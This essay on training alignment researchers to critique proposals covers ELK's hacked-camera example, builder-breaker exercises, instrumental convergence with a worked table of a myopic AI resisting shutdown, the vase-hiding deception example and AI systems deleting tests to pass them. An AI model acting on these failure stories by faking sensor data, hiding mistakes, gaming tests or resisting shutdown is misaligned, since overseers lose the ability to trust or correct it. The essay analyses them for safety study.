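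One of Xu's simple cases has a diamond and two cameras. Let d mean that the diamond is in the room, and let hx and hy mean that someone has hacked camera x or camera y. A camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked it:

- x = d OR hx
- y = d OR hy

The owner wants to know whether the diamond is there, so a good reporter answers "d". A tempting alternative is to trust the cameras when they agree, which gives the rule "x AND y". We can check whether this rule fails by listing every case.

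| Diamond there? | Hacked cameras | x shows diamond | y shows diamond | "d" | "x AND y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any or none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Neither | No | No | No | No |
| No | Only x | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Only y | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Both | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The two rules differ only in the last row. Algebra gives the same result, since (d OR hx) AND (d OR hy) simplifies to d OR (hx AND hy). The second rule therefore reports a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked both cameras.

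The AI in ELK picks actions because their predicted footage looks good, so its search could lead straight to plans that hack both cameras, as in the last row. If hackers instead struck each camera independently 1% of the time, the rule would be wrong in only one empty room in 10,000. A critic therefore needs to ask how likely a bad case is when something is searching for it.

Xu also asks whether a third rule, "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy", would be acceptable. This rule never reports a diamond that isn't there, but if a thief hacks a camera and then fails to steal the diamond, it reports that the diamond is gone. That might be fine for a burglar alarm, but not for an owner who asked where the diamond is. Looking for a flaw in the rule showed that the goal was somewhat vague.

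Small changes to the example create new difficulties. If something can block a camera's view, "x AND y" can also miss a diamond that is there. If a single hack h controls both cameras, then x and y both equal d OR h. Swapping d and h leaves these formulas unchanged, so they provide no way to distinguish a diamond from a hack. Xu responds by asking what the simple case leaves out. For instance, a real diamond affects more than two cameras, and including its other effects in the model might make it possible to distinguish the diamond from the hack.

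Xu thinks failures are easier to find largely when the goal is precise. Suppose someone wants to sort a list of n items in fewer than 2n log₂(n) comparisons. For four items the limit is 16, so they can run the algorithm on the list 4, 2, 1, 3 and count the comparisons. If they had only asked for an algorithm that is "fast enough", no count would show whether it met the goal. Xu also advises researchers not to drop an algorithm just because it feels broken, since they learn a lot by working out exactly why it fails.

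A commenter with a social science background objected that this describes engineering and mathematics more than theory. The commenter had written a thesis on whether machine guns helped insurgents more than the armies fighting them, and no single counterexample could refute an answer to that question. Much of the testing had to be done through argument, which is harder for others to check. This limits Xu's claim, because critique is easy only after someone has made the goal precise, which is hard. Many alignment proposals are still not precise enough to test mainly by counterexample.

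### Builder and breaker

Christiano describes his own version of the cycle in *My research methodology*. He alternates between thinking of an alignment algorithm and telling a plausible story about how it would lead to an AI that deceives people and resists correction. As in ELK, a single such story is enough to rule out the algorithm.

He then criticizes the story too. One of his algorithms searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the AI's video data. In his failure story, the AI predicts the video by simulating atoms. People would need all the facts about atoms to predict it equally well. Adding facts about diamonds would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave out the facts people care about.

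When Christiano filled in the details, he found that this story was impossible. The simulation would have to include the computer running it, and a computer can't simulate itself in full detail. But an AI could still use a model that was simpler or stranger than a human one, which would cause the same difficulty. He concluded that the failure could probably happen and returned to improving the algorithm.

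What he does next depends on where he is stuck:

- If he can't tell a failure story, he makes the algorithm more detailed, which usually makes a story easier to find.
- If a fully precise algorithm still has no failure story, someone should build it and test it.
- If every algorithm fails, he tries to design a new one around the known failures.
- If he can't think of a new one, he checks the old stories for contradictions, or tries to combine them into an argument that the problem has no solution.

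The ELK report presents this process as a dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who attacks them. Others have turned it into an exercise for one person or a group. For example, the Builder might propose an AI that only answers questions, arguing that something that never acts has no reason to act against us. The Breaker asks what people would do with it, since a competitor could build a dangerous AI six months later. The Builder replies that the AI could warn people about the competitor and suggest how to persuade them to stop. The Breaker can then point out that this AI has to be very good at working out what persuades people, which makes it less harmless than the AI originally proposed.

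In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski treats the exercise as a cooperative game. Both players are mapping which proposals work, but the Breaker tries to avoid accepting bad plans and the Builder tries to avoid losing good ones. This gives the Breaker a reason to look for counterexamples that rule out many similar proposals at once. A sign error in a reward formula defeats one proposal, while ELK's human simulator threatens any proposal that relies on human feedback, because the feedback fits both the intended goal and the goal of getting good feedback. Demski takes it as a good sign when a Breaker can find only fiddly technical objections, because it suggests that the informal plan is plausible and needs more detail.

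He also warns against reading a Breaker's stories as predictions. When researchers say that an AI might take over its own reward signal, they are claiming that reward alone can't rule this out, not necessarily that it will happen.

A commenter thought the game could still mislead people. Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. A Breaker says the AI might learn to care about the reward process rather than diamonds, and the Builder starts designing a complicated way to prevent this. The commenter suspected that the danger depends on training details that experimenters could investigate now, and that a group that treats each speculative danger as decisive could discard the most promising approaches and explore strange ones instead. Demski answered that the Builder can make this very argument, and that any bias might lie in how he applies the method.

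One reviewer of the ELK report wrote on ARC's forum page for it that most of its value had come from seeing the builder-breaker method in action. But the reviewer didn't find the worst-case standard compelling and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. The game can be played that way, with a Builder claiming that a plan will probably work and a Breaker attacking the probabilities. The players would then have to agree on how likely a story is, whereas in the worst-case version they only have to agree that it could happen. The probabilistic version therefore loses some of the clear feedback that makes critique easy to practise.

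### The game tree

Wentworth's version of the exercise, in *MATS Models*, covers many proposals at once. Participants list alignment strategies, how each would fail, how to patch the failures, how the patches would fail, and so on, as if humanity were playing a game against Nature. When this tree of moves gets too big, they look for problems that recur on different branches.

A small part of such a tree might look like this:

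- Reward the AI when people approve of the result.
  - The AI fakes the footage that people see.
    - Read the AI's internal state instead of the footage.
      - Nobody knows which part of that state stands for the diamond.
- Forbid the AI to cause harm.
  - The rule needs a definition of harm that the AI can apply.
    - Point to the AI's own concept of harm.
      - Nobody knows which part of its internal state stands for harm.

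The two branches start in different places and reach the same obstacle, matching the AI's concepts to human ones. Wentworth expects newcomers to find such obstacles sooner this way, as he thinks most of them waste years on dead ends or minor subproblems. He says that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all arrived at essentially this problem by very different routes. He adds that Christiano got there within months of adopting the builder-breaker method, after years on other approaches.

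This is weak evidence that the exercise works. Researchers who know each other's work may converge because they share assumptions, and Christiano's earlier years of work may have prepared him to see the problem. About 15 people in Wentworth's programme wrote their tree as one huge nested list. Wentworth found the chaos delightful, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He suggested organizing it better and perhaps assigning some people only to attack.

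### Is judging a separate skill from producing?

In the builder-breaker exercise, one player produces proposals and another judges them. Splitting the work this way makes sense if producing and judging are different abilities, and studies of brainstorming suggest that they are at least partly separate.

*From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) describes an experiment in which 138 students, in groups of three, listed ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then chose their best ideas. Some trios worked together, while in others each student worked alone and Rietzschel pooled their lists. The pooled trios produced 57 ideas on average, compared with 27 for the trios who worked together. They also had more ideas that were above average in both originality and feasibility, about 13 compared with about four. But the ideas they chose were no better. In both conditions, the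 chosen ideas were about as good as the average idea on the list, as they would have been if picked at random.

The students' selection criteria were part of the problem. In a later experiment, Rietzschel told some participants to select original ideas. Their choices scored 2.64 out of 5 for originality, compared with 2.31 for all the ideas they had produced, and were no less feasible. Participants told to select relevant ideas did no better than chance. People could recognize an original idea but tended to prefer a practical one, and those who had to choose for originality were less satisfied with their choice. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here’s a way to overcome this* describes work in which participants who selected ideas intuitively also beat chance, while those who deliberated did not.

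These experiments tested whether people can pick the best of their own ideas, not whether they can find a fatal flaw. The results also depend on the task. *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* (2024) found many ways of measuring idea selection and no agreement on which to use.

To compare people who produce ideas with people who evaluate them, Justin Berg asked 339 circus professionals to predict how audiences would respond to videos of new acts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 of them were creators, 120 were managers and 42 did both jobs. Each professional watched 10 videos, and 13,248 members of the public provided the actual audience response. Creators predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, but overrated their own. Managers did no better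 than laypeople.

Berg then ran an experiment, which Lee (2016) describes for Stanford's business school. He randomly assigned people either to come up with ideas for new products or to write criteria for judging them. Everyone then ranked four other product ideas that he had already tested on consumers. Those who had produced ideas were more likely to rank the best of the four first. That idea was also highly novel, and Berg thinks producing ideas keeps people open to unfamiliar ways of succeeding.

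This supports the view that a good critic must also be able to produce ideas. A more direct argument is that critics have to invent counterexamples. To break "x AND y", for instance, someone has to think of the case with two hacked cameras. A critic who can't think of repairs will also struggle to tell a fatal flaw from a minor one.

But Berg's results don't show that producing and judging are the same ability. Most of the managers had once been creators, so they had presumably been able to produce good acts, yet they judged new ones poorly. People seem to judge ideas better while they are also producing them, which is a reason for players in a builder-breaker exercise to swap roles. The managers also tended to undervalue unusual acts, and someone with that tendency might be an excellent Breaker but a bad judge of what to keep.

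Another study appears to link the two abilities, but it reveals little about critique because nobody asked the participants to evaluate an idea. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports that among 137 British undergraduates, those who listed more and better uses for a pen and an egg carton also did better on a second test, which the newspaper treats as a measure of idea selection. The second test was to find one word that links three others, such as "soap" for "opera", "dish" and "hand".

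Expert critics can miss a lot when they judge an idea before anyone has tried it, as research on AI-generated ideas shows. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing, of whom 49 wrote project ideas and 79 reviewed these alongside an AI system's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84, but they barely agreed with each other. When half of them sorted ideas into the best and worst quarters, the other half made the same choice about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

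In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea and writing a short paper about it. Reviewers then rated the papers. Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, which removed the AI's lead. Evidently, some weaknesses had not been visible in the proposals. Asking reviewers a narrower question may help them find flaws. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents specifically for overlap with earlier work, and the experts judged that 24% were paraphrased or largely borrowed.

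The AI systems in these studies are from 2024, so the comparison with people may be outdated, but reviewers still face the same problem. In conceptual research, nobody can spend 100 hours running the experiment, and the nearest substitute is Christiano's habit of filling in the details of a story until it breaks down.

### Can people learn to criticize better?

How much teaching appears to improve people's ability to find flaws depends on what researchers measure. The gains are clearest on tests in which students analyse short arguments. In an argument-mapping course, students draw an argument as a diagram, with each claim in a box and lines linking it to reasons and objections. A gap between two boxes often reveals an unstated premise. For instance, "The AI has a goal, so it will resist being switched off" omits the premise that the AI can plan around its off switch.

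Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a semester-long seminar of this kind at Princeton. Its students improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The study did not assign students randomly, so motivation may explain part of the difference. But the test used new arguments on other subjects, so familiarity with the exercises does not fully explain the gain.

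Philosophy degrees may have a similar effect. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) used records from more than 600,000 American undergraduates. Philosophy students scored highest on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, and stayed ahead after the researchers adjusted for differences between students when they started university. They also scored highest on a questionnaire about habits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, though people may not describe their own habits accurately. Adjusting for starting scores is better than just comparing graduates, but it can't remove every difference between students who choose philosophy and those who don't.

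The gains are much smaller when critics have to find problems in a whole paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a randomized trial with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Some reviewers attended a workshop, some received a self-teaching package, and the rest had no training. All then reviewed papers in which the researchers had planted nine major errors. Untrained reviewers found 2.1 on average, and the trained groups found about 3. The difference had disappeared when the researchers retested them six months after the training.

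Editors care about the overall quality of a review as well as the errors it catches. The self-taught group briefly scored higher than the untrained group on a general scale of review quality (2.85 versus 2.56 out of 5), but Schroter and colleagues considered the difference too small to matter to an editor. A 2023 Cochrane review by Hesselberg and colleagues combined evidence from ten randomized trials of reviewer training and concluded that training may lead to little or no improvement in peer review quality.

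These results are compatible with the gains from argument mapping. The Princeton students practised for a semester with regular feedback, while the *BMJ* reviewers had a day's workshop or a package to read at home. The students were also tested with questions about a particular gap in a few lines of argument, whereas a reviewer has to decide where to look in a long paper and which problems are worth reporting.

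Long training also seems to do little to help people scrutinise their own judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other highly educated people moral dilemmas in different orders and wordings. In one, a programme would either "save 200" of 600 people or let "400 die", which is the same outcome. The philosophers' answers shifted about as much as everyone else's. Neither encouragement to reflect first nor expertise in these particular dilemmas removed the effect. Someone can be good at analysing arguments and still not notice that the wording of a question has changed their answer.

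Berg's creators had a similar weakness. They judged other people's acts well but overrated their own. This is one reason to have someone else play the Breaker, even when the researcher is a good critic.

None of these trainees were alignment researchers, and breaking an alignment proposal differs from every task they faced. The *BMJ* reviewers could find the planted errors by reading the paper closely, but a Breaker reading the rule "x AND y" will find nothing wrong in the text. The Breaker has to think of the second hacked camera, and nobody has tested whether a course in argument mapping would help with that.

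## Knowing the standard arguments and extending them

Much of a Breaker's work as a critic is checking whether the field's existing arguments apply to a new proposal. People who have read the same argument differ a lot in how well they do this.

### Four levels of command

Instrumental convergence is a good argument to practise on because almost everyone in alignment knows it. The argument is that agents with very different goals tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In MIRI's version, the AI doesn't hate you but could use your atoms for paperclips. It would also have reason to improve itself, control resources and convince its programmers that it is friendly.

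The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal.
2. The goal covers a long enough period for preparation to pay off.
3. Having more resources and staying switched on would help with the goal.
4. The agent can get resources and prevent shutdown at a cost worth paying.

Someone can know this argument at four levels:

- **Reciting.** They can state the premises and the conclusion, usually with the paperclips.
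- **Defending.** They can answer the stock objections. If someone says that a truly intelligent AI would see that paperclips are pointless, they reply that intelligence can serve any goal.
- **Diagnosing.** Given an agent that the reading never mentioned, they can say which premise fails and how much of the conclusion fails with it.
- **Producing.** They can make an argument they have never met, with a conclusion that the original does not contain.

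Reading alone can get someone as far as defending a standard argument, because the objections and replies are both in print. In conversation, this skill is easy to mistake for deeper understanding, since most people raise the familiar objections. Changing one of the argument's premises makes the difference easier to see.

### An agent that values only the next hour

Suppose an AI makes one paperclip a minute and cares only about how many it makes between three and four o'clock. Alignment researchers call this kind of short-sightedness "myopia", and some have proposed it as a way to keep AI systems under control.

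Two possible answers sound well informed but leave out what the AI could do in an hour. One is that instrumental convergence holds for almost any goal, so this AI will also seek resources and resist shutdown. The other is that a myopic AI doesn't plan ahead, so the argument doesn't apply.

To extend this argument, suppose the AI could spend t minutes setting up a machine that doubles its output. It would then make 2 × (60 − t) paperclips instead of 60, so the machine is worth setting up if that takes less than 30 minutes. An AI that cared about a whole year would accept a setup of up to six months. The short horizon therefore rules out slow ways of gaining resources but not quick ones, and a very capable AI might have many of those.

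Now suppose the owner plans to switch the AI off, and the AI can prevent this by giving up five minutes of work.

| Planned shutdown | Paperclips if the AI allows it | Paperclips if the AI prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 3:20 | 20 | 55 |
| 3:50 | 50 | 55 |
| 3:58 | 58 | 55 |
| 4:30 | 60 | 55 |

The AI resists the first two shutdowns and allows the last two. Changing the second premise has weakened the conclusion without removing it.

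"The next hour" could also mean either a fixed hour that ends at four o'clock or a rolling hour that always starts now. At three o'clock, an AI with either goal ignores a shutdown planned for 4:30. But by 3:40 the shutdown is 50 minutes away, and the AI with the rolling hour expects 50 paperclips if it allows the shutdown and 55 if it prevents it, so it resists. An owner who announced the shutdown at three o'clock and saw no reaction could wrongly conclude that the AI was safe to switch off.

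A diagnosis can also reveal a danger outside the original argument. Neither version of the AI has a reason to plot for next year, but they also have no reason to protect it. For example, the fixed-hour AI would wreck the factory at 3:59 if doing so produced one extra paperclip.

Producing a new argument goes further than knowing the standard ones. Suppose a company finds that an AI with only hour-long goals is too limited to run a factory, so it links thousands of them together, and a manager program scores each one by how much it helps with a year-long plan. No single AI pursues a goal beyond its hour, yet the whole system may gather resources as if it had a year-long goal. Making every part myopic therefore does not guarantee that the whole system will be myopic.

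This argument is already known in the field, so a student who gives it counts as having produced it only if they had not met it before. A teacher cannot easily tell whether the student has just thought of it or remembers it from a blog post.

### Could anyone else have written the list?

One way around this problem is to ask who made an argument before anyone had published it. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) uses this standard. It lists 43 points about why Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to kill everyone and why he thinks the field is failing to prevent it. In point 41, he claims that reading the list cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that requires "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you".

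Yudkowsky is sure that some of his analysis is mistaken, but he thinks finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. Apparently nobody else had written one in the five or so years he was busy with other things, so he concludes that he is still the only person who can. He allows that others might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up, though he doubts it. In point 39 he says he worked these things out from the "null string", meaning that nobody had to argue him into them, and that he does not know how to train this ability in others.

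Paul Christiano disagrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He sees Yudkowsky's list as mainly rhetoric or teaching, not as a contribution other researchers should have prioritized. He thinks it mostly collects points people had already made, and that the choice of points reflects Yudkowsky's own interests. He also says more careful arguments about more important difficulties exist elsewhere. By his count, the ELK report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly 20 technical ones in the list, and about half of them overlap.

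Christiano is rating his own team's work, so his count is not independent. But he names the ten difficulties, and one is a good example of extending a known argument. The known argument is that training may produce a network that itself searches for a good strategy. Christiano applies it to the idea of encouraging honesty by penalizing an AI for answering slowly. The search may take longer than the answer, so the network can save time by settling for a strategy that is quick to find, even if answering with that strategy is slow. The penalty might then fail to favour honesty.

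Yudkowsky infers that few people could have written the list because few did, but this inference depends on how likely a capable person was to write it. Suppose 20 people could have written it, and each independently had a 2% chance of doing so in those five years. The chance that none did would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so silence would do little to distinguish a field with 20 capable people from a field with none. If each had a 20% chance, the chance of silence would be about 1%, and silence would be strong evidence against there being 20 capable people.

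The lower figure seems more plausible to anyone who accepts Christiano's description of the list. A capable person would have had to think of writing it, decide it was worth more than their other work, and finish it. Each point that was already in print gave them less reason to start. Nobody can rerun the test, because people who might have reached these ideas on their own now read them first.

### Yudkowsky's second test

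Yudkowsky soon tried a more direct test in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He was listing principles for corrigibility, which he describes as those you would build into an AI meant to do one limited task without destroying the world. Before publishing his list, which took him an afternoon to write, he invited readers to write a better one. He had little faith in such tests because he thought he would fail many that other people had built around things they found easy.

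One reader listed 15 ideas in about 40 minutes, and someone replied that it was the best list so far. Christiano expected the result to depend mainly on taste. Instead of a list, he offered an argument about why corrigibility might be a natural category.

In his example, an AI breaks your vase while cleaning your house. It can tell you, hide the evidence badly, or replace the vase and lie so well that you never find out. You would rate honesty well, bad hiding worse, and perfect hiding best, because you would not know the vase had been broken. Poorly rated behaviour therefore separates the honest option from the successful deception, so the distinction between them does not depend on exactly where you draw the line. Another reader said this gave them a better intuition for why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read. The example would score nothing in a contest for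 the best list, but it is closer to producing a new argument than most lists are.

Readers identified instrumental convergence in item 3 on the 40-minute list without a teacher. The item proposes an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, and whose simplest way to reach that goal is to finish its task. This removes the usual reason to avoid shutdown. A critic answered that a powerful AI might blow itself up, or destroy the world so that nobody could ever rebuild it. The AI would then have a new reason to seek power, even though it no longer avoids shutdown. Another reader defended the idea by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who works towards no longer being needed but does not leave on the first day.

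The contest also supports Yudkowsky's concession about writing, since one person can evidently have an idea and another make it readable. Jan Kulveit answered with a comment, and someone else spent about three hours expanding it into a post, *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*.

### Agreeing with an argument

Yudkowsky seems right in his narrower claim that agreeing with a list does not show that you could have written it. Christiano's own views support this, since he says elsewhere in his reply that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. That implies that many people can recognize good arguments they could not have made.

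A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a re-examination of Yudkowsky's list, reports that they would not have come up with all of Christiano's arguments, but agreed with them on seeing them and made the same predictions. Such a person can still be useful, because choosing correctly between two experts' arguments matters even for people who could not have written either.

The same comments contain a good example of diagnosis. Point 19 claims that there is no known way to train an AI to care about particular things in the world, instead of its own sensory data or reward. One commenter thought recent AI systems counted against this, because they are less likely than earlier ones to make software pass its tests by deleting the tests. Another replied that nobody knows what the current models' preferences are about or can reliably steer them. The first agreed, but pointed out that these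 are points 25 and 17, and that someone can accept both and still reject point 19, which adds a separate difficulty. The re-examination's writer had also attacked point 19, but found it hard to say why the argument seemed so weak and removed the passage.

Several of Wentworth's exercises show participants which level they have reached. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes one from the first day of his course, in which people paired up and had about ten minutes to find and discuss a disagreement about alignment. They then changed partners and could not reuse the same disagreement. Rohan noticed that he mostly had no views of his own on which to base a disagreement. He suggested finding out what experienced researchers disagree about and exploring those topics until he had a view.

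Rohan's group also did the giant text file exercise, this time on everything they knew about alignment or agency. Rohan thought it was great and wished he had spent more than an hour on it. An empty page is a mild version of Yudkowsky's null string. It gives people no argument to react to, but they can still fill it with things they have read.

In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz set out to organize Yudkowsky's points into a coherent whole and find where his own model still differed, which is more demanding than agreeing or disagreeing with each point. A student could do the same with any long list of arguments. Someone who can reconstruct the reasoning behind twenty points may be able to predict the twenty-first, which is close to coming up with it.

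### Routine and adaptive experts

The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki (1986) drew a similar distinction between routine experts, who carry out a familiar procedure quickly and accurately, and adaptive experts, who understand why it works and can change it when conditions change. Both kinds of expert can defend instrumental convergence well against the usual objections, but an adaptive expert can also handle the case of the hour-long AI.

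Abacus masters show how narrow an impressive skill can be. Hatano and Osawa (1983) studied three masters who calculated by imagining an abacus. They could remember about 15 digits at once, but they remembered letters and the names of fruit no better than ordinary people do.

Inagaki (1990) found that young children who had kept goldfish could use their knowledge more flexibly. When she asked about an animal they had not kept, such as whether someone could keep a baby frog small forever, they were more likely than other children to reason from their goldfish. For example, a child could reason that the frog will probably grow because a goldfish grows even if its owner wants it to stay small.

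Hatano and Inagaki thought that people become adaptive experts when their tasks vary, when little depends on getting the answer right at once, and when those around them value understanding over speed. A reading group could meet all three conditions by changing a premise every week and giving people time to make mistakes. But these proposals about how expertise develops come from work far from alignment, and nobody has shown that such conditions produce better alignment researchers.

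### How far does an argument transfer?

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002) argued that psychologists disagreed about transfer partly because they used the word for very different things. Their framework classifies transfer by what the person learned, what change in performance counts as success, and how much the person has to remember without help. It also compares the original setting with the new one by subject matter, place, time, purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as speaking or writing.

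Suppose a student reads about the paperclip AI on Tuesday and discusses a stamp-collecting AI with the same group that evening. This is near transfer, because almost nothing has changed. Eight months later, the student is alone, drafting a proposal for an AI that trades shares, and realizes that the AI would have a reason to hide its losses from anyone who might switch it off. The subject, place, time, purpose and company have all changed. The student also had to notice, without being prompted, that the old argument applied.

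People can understand an idea well enough to use it but not think of using it. In experiments in the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided. Among people who had first read a story about a general who split his army and attacked a fortress along several roads, about 30% did. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters succeeded.

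Asking "Which premise of instrumental convergence fails here?" tells the student which argument to use. A student may answer well and still never think of the argument when reading a real proposal. A good test would not name the argument, and would mix cases where it applies with cases where it does not.

Wentworth has an exercise for practising the missing step in the other direction. Participants choose an alignment strategy, find its closest real-world analogy, and ask what the analogy suggests about the strategy. For debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, the analogy is a jury trial, and Wentworth takes the unreliability of juries as a bad sign. Rohan thought the exercise was promising, but he struggled to think of good analogies for some strategies, and without a good analogy he got little out of the exercise. He had a similar difficulty to the people who read the story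 about the general and did not think to use it.

### Inventing before reading

Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin (2004) tested whether trying to invent a method prepares students to learn it. In their study of American ninth-graders learning statistics, some classes had to invent a way to compare exceptional performances in different sports, while others saw a method and practised it. The students asked to invent a method generally did not find the standard one, which measures how far each result is from the average relative to the usual spread.

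All the students later took a test that included a new problem requiring the standard solution. For half of each group, the test also included a worked example of that solution some questions earlier. About 60% of the inventors who had seen the example solved the problem, compared with about 30% in each of the other three groups. The example helped only the students who had first tried to invent something. A test without the example would have shown no benefit from the hours of inventing.

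Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies that compared solving problems before instruction with receiving instruction first. Students who tried the problems first scored about 0.36 standard deviations higher on understanding and transfer. The studies mostly covered school and university subjects with known answers, and the students received good instruction afterwards. In open research, there may be nobody who can provide that instruction.

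For the standard arguments in alignment, though, instruction exists. A newcomer could spend an afternoon listing ways powerful AI might go wrong before opening "AGI Ruin". Most of the list would probably be poor, but they would then read Yudkowsky's points as answers to questions they had already struggled with. Similarly, participants in Wentworth's course built a game tree in the first week, read the parts of Yudkowsky's list that most challenged their preferred strategies, and built a second tree in the fifth week. Rohan's report does not compare the two trees, so we can't tell whether the second contained new arguments or the ones participants had just read.

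### What introductory courses measure

Many people first meet these arguments in introductory courses. BlueDot Impact, which runs some of the best-known courses, mainly publishes participant numbers, course ratings and the work participants do afterwards. These figures are useful for deciding whether to fund a course, but they do not show which level of command participants reach. It is also hard to credit a course for career outcomes, because these courses attract people who already want to work on AI safety.

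Some course materials require more than recall. An early curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, from which BlueDot's alignment course developed, included a discussion question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of goals that most agents would share left out any important ones. A good answer would extend his argument. But discussions normally leave no scored record, and one strong participant can make a whole group look capable. Final projects leave a record, but they can't show improvement without comparable work from before the course.

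Instructors could find out more by setting an unfamiliar case, such as the hour-long AI, at the start of a course and a different one of similar difficulty at the end. Swapping the cases for half the participants would prevent an easier second case from looking like progress. They could mark many of the answers objectively, since whether the AI prevents a shutdown at 3:58 is a matter of arithmetic. This would measure diagnosing but not producing, though diagnosing is one level above what someone can learn by memorizing replies.

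### Recall and reasoning in AI systems

AI developers have more trouble than teachers in telling recall from reasoning, because a language model may have read almost every published argument. One way to tell them apart is to change a familiar question so that the familiar answer is wrong.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 279 difficult mathematics problems. Each had a simple variant, which the original method still solved, and a hard variant, which needed a different method. Accuracy fell far more on the hard variants, by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini. Some models applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a single phrase in primary-school problems could reduce the performance of leading models such as o1 by about 60%.

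These mistakes resemble the fluent answers about the hour-long AI. However, the hard variants may be inherently more difficult, so recall may not explain the whole drop. The models tested are also much less capable than current ones, which may handle the same changes easily. In both tests, the changed problem has a known answer, which many philosophical questions do not.

A 2024 set of decision theory questions by Oesterheld and colleagues is closer to conceptual research. Many of the questions are about agents who must choose while knowing that a similar agent is reasoning in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues separated questions whose correct answer is uncontroversial from questions on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second. The separation lets researchers measure competence without rewarding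 a model for sharing their philosophical views, but the measure would not count an argument that changed experts' minds about a disputed question.

Testing whether a model can produce a new argument is harder still. A grader would have to judge whether the argument is good and also search for earlier versions of it, in a literature that the model may have been trained on more widely than the grader has read. Gupta and Pruthi's experts at least knew they were looking for borrowed work, whereas a reviewer who reads a fluent argument and finds it convincing has not been warned to check for it.

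## Judging which research is worth pursuing

Someone who can extend arguments and break proposals still has to decide which ones deserve a year of work. Research taste, the judgement behind these decisions, consists largely of predictions. When Christiano and colleagues chose ELK, they predicted that it might contain most of the difficulty of alignment. A contestant who developed a penalty for abrupt changes predicted that the idea would survive ARC's counterexamples. After a fourth repair fails, a researcher has to predict whether a fifth is more likely to work than a fresh start.

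A single counterexample can show that a proposed penalty fails, but whether Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) was a good problem to choose remains unsettled. Decisions to stop are especially hard to learn from, because a researcher who abandons a proof never finds out whether two more months would have completed it.

### Learning from examples

In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of trained networks, described how researchers develop taste. He uses the word for any open-ended decision in a project, such as which odd result to follow up or which experiment will give a clear answer. He thinks talent matters, but that people mostly learn taste much as a neural network learns, starting with poor guesses and improving as they see more decisions and how each one turned out.

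Much of this judgment is gut feeling. Nanda also includes explicit knowledge of the field, an understanding of what the field needs, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. He warns that researchers usually gain conviction well before their intuitions are any good.

If Nanda is right, people should learn fastest where outcomes arrive fastest. A small experiment can give an answer within hours, while a choice of project may take months or years to judge. Nanda's own work is experimental, and conceptual researchers probably see even fewer outcomes. The figures below are illustrative guesses, based only on a remark by Chris Olah, who also studies the inside of networks. He wrote in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that people get only "a few pieces of feedback" on their taste each year.

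| Prediction | Outcomes an experimenter sees per year | Outcomes a theorist sees per year |
|---|---|---|
| This next step will work | 100 | 100 |
| This project will reach a clear result | 4 | 1 |
| This problem was worth choosing | 1 | 0.1 |

Researchers need about 47 finished projects to tell reliably whether their projects succeed 70% of the time or only half the time. That would take the experimenter 12 years and the theorist 47. The theorist would need 470 years to test their choices of problem in the same way.

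A careful look at one failure can teach several lessons. Even so, the table suggests that theorists can learn from their own work which lemma to try next, while their sense of which problems matter has to come mostly from other people's outcomes or opinions.

### Exercises that supply more examples

Olah's exercises are meant to replace a little slow, reliable feedback with a lot of fast, noisy feedback. Nanda's advice adds two more.

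| Exercise | Feedback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List research ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10 | An opinion on many ideas within hours | The mentor may be wrong |
| Watch what happens when other people try ideas you have had | A real outcome at no cost | They may have carried out the idea badly, or better than you would have |
| Ask researchers how they choose problems | Reasons to compare with your own | No outcomes |
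| Read the history of science and ask why some people saw what others ignored | Outcomes with decades of hindsight | Histories mostly cover the winners |
| Ask where your own research community has been wrong | Possible errors that the community shares | You are judging with the taste you are trying to check |
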